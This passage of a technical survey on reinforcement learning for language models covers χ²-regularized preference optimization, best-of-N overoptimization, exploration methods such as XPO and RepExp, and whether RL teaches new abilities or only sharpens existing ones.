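Raising β to 0.46 under a KL penalty would also hold the bad response at 0.9%, but it would limit how much the model learns from correct rewards. Suppose that on another prompt, a good response has a reference probability of 20% and correctly gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. KL regularization with β = 0.46 raises its probability only to 69%, whereas χPO with β = 0.1 raises it to 98%, because the χ² penalty is much harsher on rare responses than on common ones.

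This is a form of pessimism with a statistical basis. Let C(π) be the average of π/π_ref over π's responses, which equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference model's responses, then its average error on π's responses is at most √(C(π) · ε²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The χ² divergence therefore limits the reward's average error on the new policy's responses, whereas KL divergence gives no such limit.

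Huang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, χPO's policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most about

V · e^(2R) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the probability of failure, and V bounds the reward differences that the candidates imply. The proof also assumes that the candidates include the best policy for the regularized objective. The bound requires coverage only of π*, which theorists call single-policy coverage. For a policy that always gives one response, C is 2 if the reference model produces that response half the time and 1,000 if it does so once in a thousand times. DPO's error can depend on the worst-covered policy in the class, even when the policy it should match is well covered. The best β for χPO depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. With a default β, the bound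 scales with C(π*) instead of the square root achieved by tuning.

The team tested χPO by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged each trained model's summaries against a baseline, and the table gives the average win rates over three runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
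| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO's advantage is in robustness. DPO collapses when β is small or training is long, but at its best setting it does about as well as χPO. The rows with β = 0.005 also flatter χPO a little, since the same β is a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO. One small model and one task can't settle how much the change would matter in a large training run.

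The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model, which puts all responses on one scale. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. For general preferences, Krishnamurthy and his coauthors prove that no algorithm can offer a guarantee based on single-policy coverage, even when only two preference models are possible. They give an iterative version of χPO in which the model competes with itself, but it needs a stronger condition, roughly that the reference model covers a good reply to any policy the opponent might use.

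### When more samples can hurt

Overoptimization can happen without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a model draws N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the bad response from the example is among them, the reward model picks it. This happens about 1% of the time with 10 samples and about 63% of the time with 1,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this trade-off in a paper that appeared at the ICML conference, with Krishnamurthy again among the authors. Leaving out logarithms, they bound the shortfall from a comparison policy π* by

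R · C(π*)/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a larger sample also contains more of the rare responses that the reward model may have scored wrongly. This rise provably occurs in the worst case, so it isn't just a weakness of the bound. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.046 compared with 0.01. Best-of-N does match the best rate if N is chosen well and no response is much more likely under π* than under the reference model.

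The trouble is that N determines both how widely the method searches and how much it relies on the reward. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses N for the search and a separate number, β, to control the reliance on the reward. It has three steps.

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score each with the learned reward r̂.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over these responses equals 1. This quantity is each response's weight.
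3. Draw up to N new responses, accept each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more draw.

These steps approximate sampling from the policy that is best under a χ² penalty. In the example with β = 0.1, λ is about −0.1, the bad response has a weight of 11, and every other response has a weight of 0.99. The algorithm always accepts the bad response when drawn and accepts any other response 9% of the time. It usually stops after about 11 draws, and it returns the bad response about 1.1% of the time however large N is.

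With a suitable β, and N at least of order R · √C(π*)/ε, the shortfall is at most of order √(C(π*) · ε²). This bound matches a lower bound for all algorithms of this kind. If β is fixed, increasing N cannot bring the result below the guaranteed level.

The team drew 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the two methods with N = 8,192. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 5.6%. InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because the team tuned its parameter β but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect that the gap between the methods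 is small because the answers were either right or wrong, and under their theory best-of-N should do well in that case.

Neither χPO nor InferenceTimePessimism can correct a reward that is wrong about common responses. If the bad response in the example had a reference probability of 30%, χPO with β = 0.1 would raise that probability to 99.7%, almost as high as KL regularization would. A χ² penalty measures how rare a response was in the data, but a common response can still get the wrong score if the people comparing responses consistently misjudge it. More comparisons from the same people would not help.

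### Collecting better comparisons

When a response is missing from the data, developers can collect more. In online RLHF, the model generates new responses during training, and people or another model compare them. If the model starts to favour a bad response, that response loses the next comparisons. Online training can still miss good responses, because the model may never generate one that the reference model gives very low probability.

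*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary online DPO can fail this way with only two possible responses. For some reference model, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 short of the best for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01. The randomness of the model's own sampling doesn't provide enough exploration when the penalty is weak and the reference model has poor coverage.

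Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ)

The ỹᵢ are responses from the reference model and α is a small positive number. Since training minimises the loss, this term lowers the probability of typical reference responses. The reason it counts as optimism is in DPO's own algebra. Rearranging the formula for the reward gives

β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

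The left side is the best regularized reward any policy can get on the prompt. If the reward of y is known, a lower probability for y implies that this best reward is higher, and so that something better exists. The DPO part of the loss keeps the policy consistent with the comparisons so far, so the probability taken from y goes to responses the data have not ruled out. OLIVE explores by the same principle, but its optimistic step is a search that is NP-hard in general. XPO's loss is differentiable, so developers can train on it in the usual way, although training is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

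In each round, XPO draws one response from the current model and one from the reference model, gets a preference, adds the pair to the data, and retrains on everything collected. After T rounds, leaving out logarithms of T, the shortfall of the best policy found is at most about

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C_cov · log|Π| / T )

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the best regularized policy, that there is a limit on how far any candidate moves from the reference model, and that every round minimizes the loss exactly. C_cov is small when the policy class has high coverability, even if the reference model has poor coverage. In the example with two responses, C_cov is at most 2, so XPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β.

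Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three rounds of large batches and another model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, XPO scored 29.4 and the same procedure without the extra term scored 27.3. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They warn that chat results can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these gains could be noise.

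The factor e^(2R) is a more serious weakness of the theory. The number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor, so a reward range of 5 multiplies it by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Xie and colleagues called the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, but Chen, Chen and colleagues showed in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) that an online algorithm can avoid it.

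Chen and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons with a weak opponent. Responses with rewards 5 and 6 beat a response with reward 0 in 99.3% and 99.8% of comparisons, and telling those rates apart takes a great many comparisons. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time. XPO always takes its second response from the reference model, which becomes a weak opponent as training goes on. Their method, SE-POPO, periodically replaces the opponent with the latest trained policy. It also bases its exploration bonus on the predicted win rate against that opponent, whereas XPO's bonus depends on reward. The number of comparisons SE-POPO needs grows only polynomially with R, and they report that it beat both XPO-style and non-exploring methods on every benchmark they used. Because SE-POPO needs new comparisons, it does not remove the same factor from χPO's bound for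 fixed data.

Other researchers have criticised how optimistic methods explore. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the sampling schemes of existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently. Its own algorithm has a bound that is polynomial in every parameter, but only for a simplified problem without prompts. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that a bonus from two papers released around the same time as XPO has no effect under KL regularization, because it reduces to a constant once the reward is written in terms of the policy. That proof does not apply directly to XPO's term, which changes with the policy, but Li and colleagues also report that their best method did better than XPO on alignment tasks.

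A third group of results suggests that deliberate exploration may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that a model can learn efficiently under KL regularization by sampling from the best policy for its current reward estimate, without an exploration bonus. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) strengthens this result. Its bound on the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with powers of log T and no longer depends on the eluder dimension, a measure of how many times the learner's predictions can be badly wrong for a given class of reward functions.

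These results are consistent with Xie and colleagues' example because the newer bound contains a factor of e^(2η), where η is 1/β. For β = 1, the factor is about 7, and the KL penalty keeps the policy random enough to explore by itself. For β = 0.1, the factor is again about 485 million. The case for a method like XPO is therefore strongest when developers want a model to move far from its reference model.

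## What can reinforcement learning add to a pretrained language model?

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so training doesn't need a learned reward. The difficulty is getting the model to produce a right answer that can be rewarded. If each sample is right with probability p, it takes about 1/p samples on average to get a right answer, and about 3/p to get one with 95% probability. For p = 0.01, that means 100 and 300 samples. If p is one in a billion, the model will almost never produce a right answer during ordinary training. Much of Krishnamurthy's work since 2024 concerns how training can raise p, and whether it can do so for answers that the pretrained model almost never gives.

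### Exploring without training

A model that explored well unaided would need less help from the training method. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested whether models can do this in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), using a bandit problem with five buttons. One button pays out 60% of the time and the other four pay out 40% of the time. In each round, the model reads a description of the game and the results so far, then picks a button. A game usually lasts 100 rounds.

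A player who tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average can easily get stuck. There is a 35% chance that the best button fails on its first try while some other button gives a reward. The best button's average then stays at zero and the other's never falls that low, so the player never goes back. GPT-4 often behaved like this. In more than 60% of runs with the basic prompt, it never chose the best button after the early rounds. In some other setups, the model had the opposite problem and pressed all the buttons about equally often.

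The team varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs, and tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The only setup that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that included a hint to explore, listed each button's number of presses and average reward, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It earned rewards comparable to those of Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, but failed when the prompt left out the summary of presses and rewards.

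Those models are several generations old. Harris and Slivkins, who both worked on the 2024 paper, retested half of the task in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025). They gave models a raw record of results and asked which button had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, which partly explains the earlier failures, while GPT-5-mini was always right. On harder problems, where the best choice depended on changing circumstances, the language models generally did worse than simple linear regression.

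In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had models play the whole game, with three options and a version of the best 2024 prompt. When the options had random names and fixed rewards, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, and OLMo-3.1 did worse. This test is easier than the original because, with fixed rewards, trying each option once is enough to find the best one. Calling the worst option "Highest" raised Qwen3-32B's losses from 16% to 79% of the maximum possible, and Gemini's from 15% to 27%.

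Two other tests also had mixed results. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models that were not told to explore often settled early on a worse option. In *TextBandit* (2025), which did not let models reason before choosing, Qwen3-4B picked the best option 89% of the time and the larger Qwen3-8B only 37%. So newer models can explore in small problems, but not reliably. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026.

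### Sharpening

A model may also know more than its typical answers show. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked why a model can get better by training on its own responses when nobody marks them. The paper, which Krishnamurthy co-wrote, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. It scores each response by the model's own log-probability:

r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

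Here π_base is the base model. Sharpening means moving the model's probability towards the responses with the highest scores.

Suppose a model starts its response with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, chooses A and produces a response with a probability of only 6%. The most likely whole response starts with B and has a probability of 40%. Ten random samples include it 99.4% of the time, and the model's scores can then be used to identify it. If a response has a probability above 1/2, greedy decoding always finds it.

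Sharpening adds no outside information, because the responses and their scores all come from the base model. It saves computation, because finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, even though scoring a given response is easy. Sharpening helps when the model's most likely response is better than its typical one. If the most likely response is a misconception, sharpening makes the model repeat it more often.

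The first training route is to run best-of-N with this score in place of a learned reward, then fine-tune the model on the winners. The cost depends on coverage, the average of 1/p over prompts, with p now the probability of the most likely response. A few difficult prompts can dominate this average. If p is 0.5 on 99 prompts and 0.0001 on one, the average is about 102. To sharpen the model on all but a fraction ε of prompts, this route needs a number of samples of order

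C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

where C_cov is the coverage number and |Π| is the number of candidate models. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that draws a fixed number of responses per prompt can do much better in the worst case. Adapting the number to each prompt improves 1/ε² to 1/ε.

The second route is reinforcement learning with r_self as the reward and a KL penalty of weight β. The formula for the best policy under such a penalty then gives

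π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 0.5, the exponent is 3, which raises the B response from 40% to about 97%. Huang and colleagues analyse a version of DPO that draws only two responses per prompt. Like ordinary DPO, it needs the base model to cover every candidate policy, not just the most likely response. The most likely response must also be more probable than the second most likely by a clear margin.

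Adding XPO's exploration bonus removes the dependence on the base model's coverage. The number of samples needed then depends on how hard the model class is to explore. For a simple class with d fixed features, the method without exploration can need a number of samples exponential in d, while the method with exploration needs only a polynomial number. However, exploration requires access to the probability of any response, including ones the base model did not generate.

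In experiments, choosing the most likely of up to 50 sampled responses per prompt beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some. Most of the gain came within 10 or 20 samples. More samples sometimes hurt, partly because short responses tend to have higher probability, so the method favoured answers that skipped the reasoning.

The team then tested the fine-tuning method on four model-task pairs that had done well in the first experiment. Compared with greedy decoding, accuracy rose by 19.2% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 12.5% on ProntoQA, a logic test. The gain was 1.8% on the easier GSM8K problems. Mistral-7B gained 8.9% on MATH, with a margin of error of 5.6. The typical benefit is probably smaller, since the team chose promising pairs and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

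### Why pretraining provides coverage

Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to real text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that coverage is a better guide to how well further training will go. (Krishnamurthy is again a co-author, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.) They define the coverage profile as

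Cov_N = Pr[ π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

where π_D is the distribution of the training data, π̂ is the model, and y is drawn from π_D. This is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better. The theory assumes that the data include good responses at a reasonable rate. The team proves that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed when a correct reward picks the winner.

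Cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence between π_D and π̂ only by a constant, and KL is an average of log(π_D/π̂), so a few extreme errors can dominate it. Suppose one model makes 1% of responses too rare by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which could come from 100 tokens that are each e times too unlikely. Another makes 10% of responses too rare by a factor of 2,000. The second model has the lower KL divergence, about 0.7 compared with about 1, but at N = 1,000 it fails to cover 10% of responses, while the first fails to cover only 1%.

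Next-token training improves coverage because it penalises a model for making training responses too rare. A model that gives a training response 1/N of its true probability loses log N in log-likelihood compared with the true distribution. Training picks the model with the highest total log-likelihood, which is at least as high as the true distribution's if that distribution is in the model class. The model must therefore offset these losses by giving other training responses more than their true probability. Chen and colleagues prove that it can gain only a limited amount this way, so it cannot make many responses very rare.

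Their bound on Cov_N shrinks with more data, and part of it also shrinks as N grows. It does not depend explicitly on the length of the responses, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length and can be infinite even when coverage is good. For example, a response with a probability of 0.001 has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 examples. If a model then gives that response zero probability, its KL divergence is infinite but its coverage profile is only 0.001.

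This result applies to the exact best fit to the data. For a simplified class of models, the team proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can bring back the dependence on length, and that rescaling the gradients removes it. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted whether any of N responses would be correct better than KL divergence did.

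Nobody can measure a real language model's coverage profile directly, because the true distribution of text is unknown. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament between checkpoints, which selects the checkpoint with the fewest held-out responses to which another checkpoint assigns N times as much probability. Coverage's link to reinforcement learning is less certain than its link to best-of-N, because the minimum coverage that reinforcement learning needs is unknown.

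### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Sharpening and coverage are relevant to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes its existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Suppose training raises the chance that a single response is correct from 0.1 to 0.9 on nine problems and lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0001 on a tenth. Averaged over the ten problems, pass@1 rises from 9% to 81%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 90%. The base model therefore solves more problems when given many tries, even though the trained model is far more useful with one.

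Several groups, including Yang Yue and colleagues, reported this pattern in 2025. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues also found it in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, a common method that draws a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trained model beat the base model for small k but fell below it for large k. GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong. If p is 1 in 10,000, more than 99.9% of groups of eight responses contain no correct response.

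Krishnamurthy and his co-authors therefore rewarded novelty. Their method, RepExp, averages the model's last-layer hidden states over a response and compresses the result into a vector h of 512 numbers. The bonus for a response is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The hⱼ are the vectors of the responses used for comparison, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. If λ = 1 and the vectors have length 1, a response whose vector points in the same direction as nine earlier ones gets a bonus of 0.1, while one whose vector is at right angles to all of them gets 1.

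The team first tested the bonus without training. The model generated a large pool of responses, and RepExp picked a varied subset to check. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking more than 50% more efficient on four tasks in mathematics and programming. The method requires fewer checks but no less computation, because the model still generates the whole pool. Strong models almost always benefited, but the weakest gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their internal representations are less informative. In a preliminary test on protein design, the average number of checks needed to find a plausible sequence fell from 240 to 6.7, although the checks used software predictions instead of laboratory tests.

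For training, the team added the bonus to GRPO's reward. The trained model's pass@k no longer fell below the base model's for large k. On AIME 2024, its pass@80 matched the pass@256 of ordinary GRPO, though this estimate is rough because the contest has only 30 problems. Its responses were also less likely under the base model than those from ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the training did more than sharpen the base model. But unusual responses don't necessarily show a new ability, and the base model might still have found the same answers with more samples.

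Novelty bonuses can also harm abilities that the reward does not measure. When Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added a different bonus directly to a mathematical reward in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, the model got worse on tests of general knowledge. They avoided this by giving the bonus to a separate explorer model, then training a second model on the explorer's correct solutions. At equal compute, the second model did better than one trained with a standard method, on both single attempts and pass@64. Tuyls and colleagues tested their trained models only on mathematics, so it is unclear whether RepExp has the same side effect.

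### Choosing a strategy and improving one

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked more closely at what changes during training. They taught Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers so that it could not just reuse what it knew. "Evaluation" problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several steps. "Inversion" problems give the result and ask for the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then multiplying by 4 gives 7 modulo 11, the starting number was 7.

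The model can work forward through the steps or backward from the end. Either strategy can solve both kinds of problem, but working forward suits evaluation and working backward suits inversion. The team fine-tuned separate models on forward solutions, backward solutions, or a random mixture of the two, using problems of two to five steps. They then applied reinforcement learning and tested the models on problems of six to nine steps.

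| Strategy in the examples | Test problems | Accuracy before RL (%) | After RL on 2–5 steps (%) | After RL on 6–9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Mixed | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |
| Mixed | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |

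The mixed model initially chose its strategy at random. Within about 40 training steps, it had learned which strategy suited which problem, which accounts for most of its gain. Models that had seen only one strategy never discovered the other. Improving a strategy took longer and required harder problems. The backward model's accuracy on inversion rose from 38.9% to 96.0% when it trained on problems of six to nine steps, but fell when it trained on easier ones.

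The team also tested problems that chain several smaller ones together. When fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to chains of three to five parts. Without two-part chains in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve each part.

This finding supports the view that reinforcement learning works with what the model already has. But it comes from a small model, an artificial task and at most 1,000 training steps, and other 2025 results suggest otherwise. Lifan Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that long training on difficult problems extends what a model can solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge both results and say that perhaps the most important open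 question is how training gets beyond known strategies.

Part of the disagreement is about what a model "can already do". A language model gives almost every text some probability, so the base model could produce nearly any answer with unlimited samples. It is more useful to ask whether training makes an answer practical to find when the base model would need millions of samples.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 show how a model could do this by choosing its own practice problems, an approach called autocurriculum. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner asks a teacher for worked solutions only to problems it currently gets wrong. Each round fixes a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so the number of demonstrations grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate. For 99.9% accuracy, ignoring other factors,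 that means about 7 demonstrations instead of 1,000. The learner still needs the larger number of problems, along with a reliable checker, a perfect teacher and a model class that contains a perfect solution. The simplest version of the proof also assumes deterministic models and one right answer per problem. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies semiautomata, where a long computation is a chain of short ones. If a base model gets each 10-step block right half the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 blocks of a 200-step problem right about once in a million tries, the same odds as guessing the code of the combination lock. If the learner instead learns short problems first and combines them, the base model needs a reasonable chance of solving only the short blocks. The proof assumes that each state contains everything needed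 to compute the next, which is not generally true of the single tokens in a model's written reasoning.
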